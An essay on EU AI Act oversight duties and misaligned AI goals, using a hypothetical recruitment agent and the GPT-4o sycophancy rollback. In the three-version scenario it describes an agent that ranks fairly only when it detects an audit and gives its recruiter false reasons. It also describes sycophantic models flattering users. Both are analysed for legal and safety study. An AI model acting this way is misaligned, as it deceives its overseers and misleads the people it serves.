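# Human Oversight Requirements and the Problem of Misaligned AI Goals

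## What human oversight and goal alignment mean

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people monitor an AI system while it is in use and can understand it, override its output and stop it. The European Union's High-Level Expert Group on AI listed "human agency and oversight" first among seven requirements for a trustworthy system in its non-binding *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its Article 14 makes human oversight a legal requirement for systems classed as high-risk.

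Goal alignment, unlike oversight, is a concept from technical research on machine learning. It is the match between what a system in effect pursues and what the people it serves intend. Because oversight is something people do and alignment is a property of the system, an employer can closely oversee a misaligned system or leave an aligned one unwatched.

### Oversight and its three arrangements

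*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a preprint by twenty researchers from computer science, psychology, law and neighbouring fields, defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task to a sufficient degree. "Deliberate" means that an organisation has given someone the job and trained them for it. This overseer monitors the system's operation and output against a benchmark, such as a performance threshold or a legal standard, and intervenes when the benchmark or professional judgment requires it. On this definition, oversight is effective only if it makes harm less likely or less severe, however much authority the overseer has.

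One example from Gaube and colleagues is a hospital tool that searches head scans for bleeding. The radiologist who reads the scan with the tool's help is a user. The overseers are a senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses and a safety officer who watches for a slow decline in the tool's performance. Gaube and colleagues use "intervention" to cover everything from correcting a single report to retraining the system. They distinguish real-time oversight, which acts on single outputs, from systemic oversight, which acts on the system itself. The distinction matters for goals because overriding an output leaves whatever produced it unchanged. The powers that Article 14 gives the overseer (to understand, monitor, override and interrupt) belong mostly to real-time oversight.

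The 2019 guidelines name three arrangements for oversight. Under *human-in-the-loop*, a person can intervene in every decision cycle. Under *human-on-the-loop*, a person monitors the system as it runs and steps in when necessary. Under *human-in-command*, a person decides whether and how the organisation uses the system.

People use "in the loop" and "on the loop" loosely. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) proposes a stricter reading based on cause and effect. A human is in the loop if the process can't produce a decision without that person's contribution, and on the loop if the process reaches a decision by default but the person can stop or change it. A rule that the computer acts only after approval therefore puts the person in the loop, while a rule that it acts unless someone vetoes within a minute puts the person on the loop, even though the two rules look similar.

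The same person can be in the loop for some decisions and on the loop for others. Suppose a company's software sends job interview invitations only after a recruiter approves them, but sends rejections unless she objects. She is in the loop for the invitations and on the loop for the rejections. If she instead reads the week's rejections on Friday, after they have been sent, she can only change later decisions. Baum and Laux call this asynchronous involvement. A personnel director who decides that the software may handle junior posts but not senior ones is in command.

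Baum and Laux classify the oversight that Article 14 requires as corrective, like the switch. They add that occupying the overseer's position is not enough to satisfy the article, because the overseer must also be prepared and able to intervene effectively. The corrective reading fits the article's text, which refers to disregarding, overriding or reversing an output, since an overseer can do these only after the output exists.

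### Goal alignment

*AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), a long survey of the field, describes the aim of alignment research as making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. It says the field focuses more on a system's objectives than on its capabilities. A misaligned system may therefore be very good at doing something nobody asked for.

Their simplest case is CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs through a level to collect a coin. In a 2022 experiment that the survey reports, Di Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels with the coin at the far end. When they moved the coin for testing, the agent often ran to the end of the level without collecting it. The agent could still run and jump as well as before, but it had learned to pursue the end of the level instead of the coin. The results didn't show this while the coin was at the end, because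 reaching the end also meant reaching the coin.

Suppose an overseer had been able to watch the training runs and stop the game. She would have seen the agent reach the coin repeatedly and found nothing to override, because the agent was accurate by the only measure available. Yet it had the wrong goal. The researchers exposed that goal by changing the test, and watching the training runs more closely would not have revealed it.

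Ji and colleagues distinguish two ways a system can acquire a wrong goal. In *reward hacking*, developers train the system on a proxy that is easier to measure than what they want, and the system gets good at the proxy. In *goal misgeneralisation*, the training signal may be correct, but the system learns a different goal that coincided with the right one during training, as the end of the level coincided with the coin. They acknowledge that the two can be hard to tell apart. How the system acquired the goal matters less to an overseer than the result, but it matters to whoever has to repair the system.

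A system's "goal" here means whatever its outputs reliably bring about across changing circumstances, which need not imply that the system has a mind. This meaning fits the AI Act's definition of an AI system, which covers machines that infer outputs "for explicit or implicit objectives" and is reproduced in an unofficial copy in Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*. An implicit objective is one that nobody wrote down. The Act also uses the term "intended purpose" for what the provider says the system is for. A system's objective can differ from that purpose, as in CoinRun, where the purpose was to reach the coin but the system's objective was to reach the end of the level.

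An AI system's goals are also always aligned with those of a particular person or group. A system can do what its owner intends and still wrong other people, for example by carrying out an employer's wish to hire no one over fifty. The stated aim of Article 14 is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, not to protect the employer's intentions as such, so a wrong goal falls within that aim only when it threatens one of these.

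### Whom the duties bind, and from when

The AI Act divides the work of human oversight between two parties. The *provider* builds a system, or commissions someone else to build it, and markets it or brings it into use. The *deployer* uses the system under its own authority. A company that builds a recruitment tool for its own personnel department is both provider and deployer.

Article 14 applies only to *high-risk AI systems*, which are those that fall under the uses listed in the Act's Annex III or the regulated products in its Annex I. Annex III includes employment, as the National Law Review notes in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), along with education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The Act exempts free and open-source systems unless they are high-risk, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

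Article 14 places the duty primarily on the provider. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design and develop the system so that natural persons can effectively oversee it during use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. It must then supply the system in a form that lets the overseers do their work.

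The deployer's side is in Article 26. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the central obligation: the deployer must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. It must also

- use the system according to the provider's instructions and monitor its operation on the basis of those instructions;
- see to it that input data under its control are relevant and sufficiently representative;
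- suspend use, and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, when it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even if used as instructed;
- keep the system's automatic logs, so far as it controls them, for at least six months.

An employer must also tell workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk AI system on those workers. A deployer whose system helps make decisions about people must tell them it is being used. For example, a job applicant must be told that an AI system was used in the selection.

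The deployer must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, so its staff will tend to look for the faults the provider thought of. If the provider does not know that its system learned the wrong goal, the instructions are unlikely to include checks for one. Article 26 leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources for oversight, so it can look further, but the monitoring clause does not require it to.

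None of this applies yet. The high-risk duties for listed uses such as recruitment were due to start on 2 August 2026. Shortly before then, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The legislators said they did this because technical standards and national supervisory authorities were both late, and compliance without them would have cost much more.

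The Act will apply to systems already on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Until then, the provider may keep selling units of the same type and model. A recruitment system first sold to private firms in October 2027 could therefore stay outside Articles 14 and 26 for years. How long it does so will depend largely on whether an update to the underlying model counts as a significant change of design, since providers make such updates often. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

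### One recruitment agent in three versions

Suppose an employer with several hundred vacancies a year buys an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, to read applications, score them and rank the applicants for each post. The software company that sells the agent is the provider, and the employer is the deployer. The overseer is a trained recruiter who sees every ranking, can reorder it, and can switch the agent off. The employer wants the most suitable people at the top, and the agent can fail the employer in three different ways.

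In the version with an *ordinary error*, the agent has the right goal but makes a mistake. An applicant from Lisbon lists a *licenciatura*, a first university degree. The agent misreads it as a trade licence and ranks her sixtieth instead of sixth. Correcting that one entry fixes the ranking.

In the version with an *open wrong goal*, the agent reads every diploma correctly but ranks applicants by how long they will probably stay, and it does so whether or not anyone is watching. Either of the routes that Ji and colleagues describe could have produced this goal. The provider may have used length of stay as its measure of a good hire, because personnel files record the day somebody left and seldom record how suitable they were. Or it may have trained the agent on managers' ratings of suitability, in a set of firms where the well-rated people also happened to stay. Even if its predictions are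 excellent, the agent pushes down the best-qualified applicants, who have other offers and tend to move on. Correcting entries in their files does not help them, since the files contain no mistake. If people with small children or sick parents also have shorter predicted stays, the agent disadvantages them too, and the fault then affects fundamental rights as well as the employer's interests.

In the version with a *concealed wrong goal*, the agent ranks applicants by how long it predicts they will stay when it is in daily use, but by suitability when it expects an audit. Here "expects" means that the agent's input contains signs of a test, such as forty invented applicants arriving in one batch from an unfamiliar account, and that its rankings vary with those signs. The agent can also conceal its goal by giving a false report, for example by telling the recruiter that an applicant came ninth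 because of thin experience when the predicted stay decided the ranking. A training process that rewarded long stays in ordinary operation and good marks in audits could in principle produce this behaviour without anyone planning it.

Researchers call a system *corrigible* if it is disposed to accept correction, modification and shutdown without resisting. Corrigibility is separate from having the right goal. The agent with the open wrong goal may be entirely corrigible, in which case the provider can easily retrain it once the employer discovers the fault. The agent with the concealed wrong goal might also never interfere with the off switch, but its behavior keeps its overseers from learning that they have a reason to use it.

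The three agents may sometimes produce the same bad shortlist. The employer's legal duties and the recruiter's powers are the same in each case. The question is which of the three faults a duty of human oversight addresses, and whether that duty can address the wrong goals at all unless the system is honest with its overseers and lets them correct it.

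## What the guidelines and Article 14 ask oversight to achieve

Neither the oversight passage of the 2019 guidelines nor Article 14 mentions an AI system that pursues the wrong goal. Both may still cover such a system if the faults and harms they mention are broad enough to include it and the overseer's powers can help against it. Whether they do depends largely on a few words, some of which the legislators changed between the first draft of the AI Act and the final text.

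### The guidelines and their assessment list

The web page *Human Agency and Oversight* repeats the guidelines' statement that human oversight helps ensure that a system does not undermine human autonomy or cause "other adverse effects". This purpose is broad enough to cover harm from any source, including a wrong goal as well as a misread diploma.

The full definitions of the three arrangements are also broader than their names suggest. Human-on-the-loop includes the ability to intervene during the system's design cycle, and human-in-command includes oversight of the system's wider economic, social, legal and ethical impact. Both can therefore cover the system's goals. Someone with a say in the design of the recruitment agent could object to length of stay as the measure of a good hire before the provider trained it. The expert group accepted that human intervention in every decision cycle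 is often neither possible nor desirable, and proposed that the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs.

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's earlier *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) listed ten requirements in alphabetical order, including "Governance of AI Autonomy (Human oversight)". Respect for human autonomy was a separate requirement. The draft's glossary defined AI systems as systems that, "given a complex goal", decide on the best actions to achieve it. Under this definition, the goal comes from people, which leaves out a system that learned a different goal in training.

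In July 2020 the High-Level Expert Group on AI turned the guidelines into a questionnaire, the *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020), for organisations that want to assess their own systems. Its oversight questions cover which of the three arrangements applies, whether the system is self-learning or autonomous, and whether the overseers have had specific training. They also cover whether there are mechanisms to detect and respond to undesirable adverse effects on users and other people the system affects, and whether there is a stop button or a procedure to abort an operation safely. If the system is self-learning or autonomous, a further question is whether the organisation has taken specific control measures to reflect that. The trial version in the 2019 guidelines also included a question, dropped from the final oversight questions, about whether the stop procedure ends the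 process entirely, ends it in part, or hands control to a person.

None of them is about goals. ALTAI covers goals under technical robustness and safety, where the High-Level Expert Group on AI asks whether the organisation has a well-defined process to monitor if the system is "meeting the intended goals". ALTAI warns in a footnote that performance metrics are an abstraction of the system's actual behaviour, and suggests that a supervisory mechanism monitor application-specific parameters. For the recruitment agent, this could mean tracking how well the people it recommended did their jobs, as well as how long they stayed.

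ALTAI also asks whether the organisation has considered the consequences of the system "learning novel or unusual methods to score well on its objective function", which comes close to describing reward hacking. But it asks this only of organisations whose systems use continual learning, meaning they keep learning while in use. A provider that trains its recruitment agent once and then freezes it would skip the question, although a system can learn to exploit a proxy just as well before release. ALTAI thus leaves the checking of goals mainly to the people who test for reliability, and its oversight questions deal with staff who watch the system and intervene.

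### The aim in 14(2) and the proportionality rule in 14(3)

Article 14 is narrower than the guidelines. Its first paragraph requires oversight only while a system is in use, so the duty does not include intervention during the design cycle, which the guidelines count as human-on-the-loop oversight.

The second paragraph extends the article's protective aim to risks that may emerge when people use the system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way. This aim covers the open wrong goal, even though both conditions describe what people do and not a system that departs from its purpose. If the recruiter uses the agent exactly as the provider intended and the agent ranks applicants with small children lower, a risk to fundamental rights has emerged under the intended use, and nobody has to show that the recruiter misused it.

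The paragraph adds that oversight is meant "in particular" for risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 66*, a reproduction of one of the Act's introductory paragraphs, lists those requirements: risk management, data quality, documentation and record-keeping, transparency, and robustness, accuracy and cybersecurity. Several of them deal with goals more directly than Article 14 does. They were already in the Act's first draft, the European Commission's *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021), and the adopted Act keeps their substance. Data governance must cover the provider's assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". A provider that uses length of stay to represent suitability has made such an assumption. The provider must also test the system against metrics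 suited to its intended purpose, and the Act defines "performance" as the system's ability to achieve that purpose.

So the Act's main defence against a bad proxy is the provider's own development work, and the overseer has to deal with any risk which that work fails to remove.

Paragraph 3 makes the amount of oversight depend on the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. An agent that sends rejections by itself needs more oversight than one that only suggests an interview order. According to the European Commission's consolidated text, the provider must identify both its own oversight measures and the deployer's before it sells the system or puts it into service. It will naturally scale them to the risks it has found. An undiscovered wrong goal makes a system look safer than it is, so the proportionality rule can lead even a careful provider to supply too little oversight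 for the systems that need it most. The reference to autonomy partly offsets this, because a provider can judge how much a system does by itself without knowing what goal it pursues.

### The five powers in 14(4)

Paragraph 4 is unusually detailed, listing five things that the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), laws already in force in South Africa, Uganda, Bahrain and Argentina also call for a person to take part, though in less detail.

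Under point (a), the overseer must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, including to detect and address "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". This is the only one of the five powers that concerns finding faults in the system itself, so it matters a good deal which faults those words cover.

Point (b) requires that the overseer be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. In the human agency part of ALTAI, the expert group asks whether the organisation has procedures to avoid over-reliance, but Article 14 requires only awareness. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* cites effective oversight under Article 14, including this awareness, as a key example of a requirement that traditional compliance tests cannot easily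 address. An inspector can press a stop button to see if it works, but has no comparable way to check whether a busy recruiter remains aware of the bias. Even a fully aware recruiter learns from that awareness only that she should be careful with the ranking, not what the agent ranks by.

Point (c) requires that the overseer be able to interpret the output correctly. It is meant to prevent misreadings, such as taking a score of 82 for a percentage when it is a place on a relative scale. But if the 82 is really a prediction of how long the applicant will stay, a recruiter who interprets it correctly also discovers that the agent has the wrong goal. Whether she can do so depends on how the agent acquired that goal. If the provider deliberately trained the agent on length of stay, the provider knows what the number represents and can explain it in the instructions. If the agent learned the wrong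 goal from ratings of suitability, the provider also believes that the number measures suitability and will pass on that mistake.

Points (d) and (e) are remedies that work regardless of what caused the problem. Point (d) addresses bad outputs by letting the overseer decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output. The recruiter can move a well-qualified applicant back up the list without knowing why the agent ranked her lower. Point (e) addresses harm in progress by letting the overseer intervene in the system's operation or bring it to a halt in a safe state. For the recruitment agent, a safe state might mean that no applicant receives a rejection from a batch that the recruiter stopped halfway.

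None of the five points expressly empowers the overseer to change the system's goals. That is the provider's responsibility, and it must correct, withdraw or recall the system once it has reason to think the system does not conform to the Act.

### Whether a reliable system can be dysfunctional

An anomaly is a departure from a pattern. The agent with the open wrong goal ranks by length of stay every time, so a recruiter who compares this week's rankings with last week's will find no anomaly. To find one, she has to compare the rankings with something outside the agent, such as her own ranking of the same forty applicants.

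"Dysfunction" is more promising, because whether a system functions badly depends on what it is for. The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use that the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, its promotional and sales materials and statements, and its technical documentation. If these describe an agent that puts the most suitable applicants first, an agent that ranks by length of stay is failing at its function, even if it runs smoothly. The inclusion of sales material helps the employer, because a provider that promised "the best-qualified candidates" in a brochure can't easily defend itself by citing a technical annex that defined quality as retention.

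But the provider also writes all of these documents. If they all describe a tool that predicts how long applicants will stay, then the agent serves its intended purpose, and the employer has bought the wrong product. The word "dysfunction" does not cover this mismatch between the intended purpose and what the employer wanted. Any discrimination that results is still a risk to fundamental rights under paragraph 2.

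"Unexpected performance" leads to a similar result. The Act defines performance as the ability to achieve the intended purpose, so an agent that reliably pursues something else performs badly. Whether this is unexpected depends on what the overseer had reason to expect. If the provider measured the agent's accuracy by how well it predicted who would stay, the declared figure will be high and results in daily use will match it.

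On balance, the wording can cover a system that reliably does the wrong thing, provided that the stated purpose is the right one. Because it says "including", the overseer may also monitor for faults other than these three kinds. But a consistently wrong goal is hard to detect, because the faults that are noticeable on their own are irregular. The overseer can recognize such a goal only by comparing what the system did with an independent standard of what it should have done. Article 14 does not expressly require anyone to give the overseer that standard.

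### The two-person check in 14(5)

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that matches faces in a crowd to a database. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. This puts people in the loop under Baum and Laux's proposed causal test, because the deployer may not act on a match without them.

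The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under Union or national law. Recital 73, the introductory paragraph accompanying Article 14, adds that the two people may come from the same organisation and that one may be the person who operates the system. It also states that automatically recording their separate checks in the logs could be enough.

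This two-person check is the Act's most demanding form of oversight, and it is meant to catch an ordinary error, in which the system matches a face to the wrong person in the database. Two people who look separately are less likely to miss a false match than one. But they see only the matches the system reports. If the system had learned to ignore a certain group of people, every match it reported could be correct, and both reviewers would confirm all of them.

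### What changed after the 2021 proposal

Negotiators changed the wording of Article 14 but kept its structure almost intact. They also changed the Act's definition of an AI system, on which Article 14 depends.

| Provision | 2021 proposal | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Extent of oversight, 14(3) | No general rule | Commensurate with risks, autonomy and context |
| Understanding, 14(4)(a) | "fully understand the capacities and limitations" | "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" |
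| Detecting faults, 14(4)(a) | "as soon as possible" | No reference to speed |
| Stopping, 14(4)(e) | A stop button or similar procedure | The same, with a halt "in a safe state" |
| Biometric check, 14(5) | Two people confirm | Two qualified people confirm separately, with exemptions |
| Definition of an AI system, 3(1) | "human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" |

The change from "fully" to "properly" made the duty possible to meet. Nobody fully understands a large neural network, so the 2021 wording would have put many providers in breach immediately unless regulators read "fully" less strictly. But the overseer now needs to understand only the *relevant* capacities and limitations. Full understanding would presumably have included what the system is really optimising, whereas the adopted text covers this only if someone has identified it as relevant.

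The 2021 definition of an AI system, like the expert group's 2018 glossary, assumed that people had set the system's objectives. The adopted definition also covers implicit objectives, and Recital 12, which explains it, states that a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose in a specific context. The legislators therefore recognised the gap in which a wrong goal can arise, but they did not add to Article 14 any duty to look for it.

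### Recital 73 and its legal weight

A sentence in recital 73 is the closest the Act comes to requiring corrigibility. Under it, oversight measures should, where appropriate, guarantee two things: that the system has built-in limits on its operation which it cannot override, and that it is "responsive to the human operator". Responsiveness is a property of the system, whereas the five powers in Article 14 are things a person must be able to do. The recital also mentions mechanisms that help the overseer decide whether, when and how to intervene, or to stop a system that "does not perform as intended". That phrase describes a system with a wrong goal better than "anomalies", the term in Article 14, does.

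A built-in constraint limits what the system can do, whatever goal it pursues. If the provider blocks the recruitment agent from reading parental-leave records, it reduces the harm from the open wrong goal even if nobody discovers that goal, though the agent may still infer much of the same information from gaps in a CV. Baum and Laux call this kind of control anticipatory because people set the boundaries before the system acts, then revise them based on how it behaves. They think it may still work for AI agents that act too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to correct individual decisions. They also insist that people must be able to revisit the boundaries, since a choice that nobody can revisit is simply part of the design. Responsiveness concerns whether the system does what people tell it to do when they intervene, so it is closer to corrigibility than constraints are.

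The sentence uses "operator" loosely. The Act defines the term to include importers and distributors, who have no role in instructing a recruitment agent. Here it presumably means the person controlling the system.

It is also only a recital, part of the preamble that gives the reasons for an EU law. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a preamble has no binding legal force and cannot justify a departure from the law's provisions. Courts do use recitals to choose between meanings that an article's wording allows, so Recital 73 can help to settle what "effectively overseen" means in Article 14(1). A regulator could cite it to argue that a system that does not respond to a stop command fails to meet that standard. But the recital cannot by itself oblige a provider to test for responsiveness, and it is also qualified by the words "where appropriate".

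### Residual risk or general controllability

The guidelines and Article 14 support two readings of what human oversight is for. On the residual-risk reading, the provider first builds a system that basically works, and oversight deals with the remaining dangers. On the controllability reading, people must be able to direct and stop any high-risk system as a matter of principle, and that control must extend to the system's goals.

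The binding text supports the residual-risk reading. Article 14(2) refers to risks that persist despite the other requirements, and recital 66 lists oversight as one safeguard among several. The 2021 proposal also set an order for risk management: the provider eliminates or reduces risks through design, then controls those it can't eliminate, and informs and trains users. It must judge any remaining risk to be acceptable and tell the user about it. Article 14 is broader than a strict reading of this order would suggest. It covers risks that "may emerge" and gives persisting risks only as a particular case, whereas the strict reading would limit oversight to remaining risks the provider already knows about, which could never include an undiscovered wrong goal.

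The case for controllability rests more on the requirement's history and the recitals. The expert group's 2018 title for the requirement referred to governing AI autonomy. Recital 27 of the Act restates the group's seven principles, which it calls non-binding, and its description of human agency and oversight includes people's ability to appropriately control and oversee how a system functions. *Human oversight of AI systems*, in the legal commentary In Principle, traces mandatory oversight to respect for human autonomy and interprets it as a decision by European lawmakers to give humans primacy. If that interpretation is right, a person's authority over a system does not depend on how well the system works, and it would be strange to exempt the system's goals from that authority.

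The residual-risk reading is the better account of Article 14, because the article states its own aim and the recitals cannot replace it. The choice of reading matters less than one might expect for the recruitment agent with the open wrong goal. That agent is entirely controllable, since it accepts every correction, so the provider may have satisfied Article 14 on either reading. Controllability lets people correct a goal but does not oblige anyone to find out what the goal is, so a regulator who wanted to fault the agent's goal would do better to start with the rules on data and testing.

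If an agent evades or resists correction, then under the controllability reading its provider has breached Article 14 by selling a system that people cannot effectively oversee, even if no applicant has yet come to harm. Under the residual-risk reading, a regulator would first have to show what risk this behavior creates to health, safety or fundamental rights.

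## Human agency: protection from being steered by the system

The 2019 guidelines put human agency in the same requirement as human oversight, and oversight depends on agency. A recruiter who can reorder every ranking has little control if the system that produces the rankings can persuade her not to change them.

*Human Agency and Oversight* quotes the requirement's opening principle, that AI systems should "support human autonomy and decision-making". The passage on agency applies this to users, who should have the knowledge and tools to understand a system to a satisfactory degree and, where possible, to assess or challenge it. The system should also help them make better-informed choices in accordance with their goals. The expert group warned that some systems influence behaviour in ways that people have trouble detecting, including unfair manipulation, deception, herding and conditioning.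 It also considered the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing to be key when that decision has legal or similarly significant effects.

The goals in this passage are the user's, not the system's. The passage therefore covers a system's own wrong goal only when the system pursues it by influencing what people think or do. The recruitment agent that ranks by length of stay mostly doesn't do this, because apart from automation bias, the recruiter remains free to disagree. The passage would apply if the agent had learned to compliment recruiters' instincts because they then approve its rankings more readily. It would be influencing the people whose job is to catch its wrong goal.

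### The ban in Article 5(1)(a)

The passage's closest legal descendant is a ban in Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists prohibited practices. The ban is not limited to high-risk systems, and unlike Article 14 it already applies, since 2 February 2025. Holla, a law firm, notes that it takes effect only when all of its conditions are met. In the wording that an unofficial copy of *Article 5* reproduces, they are these:

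- someone markets, puts into service or uses an AI system that deploys subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques";
- the objective or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
- they take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken;
- this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to someone else.

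The ban in the 2021 proposal covered only subliminal techniques. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* traces how legislators added manipulative and deceptive techniques and extended the ban to distortion that is merely an effect of the system. That extension is important for a wrong goal that nobody intended, because a provider can't escape the ban simply by showing that nobody wanted to distort anyone's behaviour.

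The word "purposefully" suggests the opposite. If it refers to a person's purpose, the ban does not cover flattery that a system learned in training. Such flattery can be covered if the technique itself only has to work towards steering people. The second reading seems better, because a ban on unintended distortion would lose much of its point if it applied only to techniques that someone chose deliberately.

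The harm condition excludes far more. The European Commission's *Recital 29* describes significant harm as including "sufficiently important adverse impacts" on physical or psychological health or on financial interests. A chatbot that tells a man that a quarrel was all his sister's fault may well impair his judgment, but the harm is probably too small. If it encourages him to put his savings into a hopeless business, the harm may be large enough. Harm to third parties also counts, so the flattered recruiter's case could qualify because of the harm to applicants she rejects. A regulator would still have to show that she would otherwise have decided differently, which is hard to do for any one person. Researchers can show such an effect in groups by comparing people given a flattering system with people given a different one or none.

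### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Sycophancy is the tendency of a language model to agree with, flatter or validate its users even when criticism would serve them better. The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI started to release on 24 April 2025 and began to withdraw four days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

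OpenAI had not intended to make the model sycophantic. In the last stage of training, OpenAI has a model write responses, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model towards responses that score higher. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. This fits Ji and colleagues' description of reward hacking, with users' approval used as a proxy for what benefits them.

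The checks before release failed to catch the model's sycophancy. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage, and it released the update because of the positive signals from users. Approval had shaped the training, and OpenAI then treated it as evidence that the training had worked, so a model that had become better at winning approval would naturally pass.

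The episode also partly supports human oversight. The testers' unease was justified, OpenAI saw the problem within two days of full release, and the rollback took about 24 hours. As far as anyone knows, the model pursued its wrong goal openly, flattering testers and customers alike, and did nothing to prevent its replacement. But the testers were experienced model designers who knew OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's written account of how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy. Most of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users (the figure in OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*) had no such standard in mind when the chatbot told them they were right.

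### How flattery affects judgment

Sycophancy did not disappear with that update. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When Reddit users had judged a poster to be in the wrong, the models still sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a model that was either sycophantic or not. After eight turns, those with the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or take other steps to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more. In a related experiment, believing that the reply came from a person rather than an AI made no significant difference to these judgments. Labelling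 replies as AI-generated is therefore unlikely to protect people from sycophancy.

People need not be vain for this to happen. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, model a perfectly rational person who has seen some evidence *d*₀, adopts a hypothesis *h*\* that fits it, and asks a chatbot for more. An impartial chatbot would draw its examples from the world as it is, and with enough of them the person would settle on the hypothesis closest to the truth. A sycophantic chatbot draws its examples from *p*(*d* | *h*\*), meaning that it supplies what one would expect to see if the person were already right. Averaged over the hypotheses people might start with and the examples they might get, the probability of any hypothesis *h* after one such example *d*₁ is what it was before:

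E[*p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁)] = *p*(*h* | *d*₀)

As a group, then, people learn nothing, while each person sees one confirming example after another and becomes surer of *h*\*. The person's only mistake is to assume that the examples are unbiased.

Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people, who had to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6 with a chatbot's help. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but a natural first guess is that they go up by two. When the chatbot supplied random even numbers, 29.5% of those who gave a final answer found the rule. With default GPT-5.1, only 5.9% did, and their confidence rose about as much as it did with a deliberately sycophantic chatbot. Slightly more people, 11.8%, found the rule with a version instructed to praise them enthusiastically, which suggests that the choice of examples mattered more than the compliments. An overseer who believes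 that the recruitment agent ranks by experience, and who asks it for cases that illustrate this, runs the same risk of becoming more confident in a wrong belief.

The largest of these experiments on decisions suggests the opposite. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 participants ten tasks each from a set of 30, including investing, forecasting and sharing money. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Yet it moved people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together, compared with people who had no chatbot, and it improved accuracy on tasks with a correct answer. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that it would push people further apart.

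The results are compatible, because Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering adviser with a frank one, while Conlon and Schwardmann's main comparison was with no adviser. Even biased advice can contain useful information. When Conlon and Schwardmann made their chatbot more sycophantic, the moderating effect shrank. The comparison with a frank system is more relevant to an overseer, since she will be working with some system anyway. She also has a harder task than these participants did, because she is asking the system about faults in its own work.

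Users' ratings can mislead a developer about which version of a model is better. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, built four versions of one model and measured how often each answered factual questions accurately when a user kept pushing for a wrong answer. The version instructed to put accuracy first scored 81.9%, the unmodified model 59.6%, and the most sycophantic version 8.7%. In two studies with 200 and 198 participants, people found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and they rated the most sycophantic version no differently from the unmodified model. A developer who selected models by such ratings would discard the accurate version and have no reason to prefer the unmodified model to the most sycophantic one.

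There is less evidence of harm. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in how often people changed their opinions or in the quality of the emails they wrote. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants enjoyed the more sycophantic chatbot less, so there may be a limit to how much flattery pays commercially. Severe cases seem rare in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai, found severe potential for distorting a user's view of reality in 0.076% of them. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 such cases daily.

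### Product fault or wrong goal

The whole GPT-4o episode can be explained without the word "goal". OpenAI gave a training signal too much weight, had no test for the fault that resulted, and overruled the testers who had doubts. These are failures of design and quality control, and the fix was to restore the old version and write the missing test. On this view, talk of goals adds nothing to the explanation and misleadingly suggests that the software wanted something.

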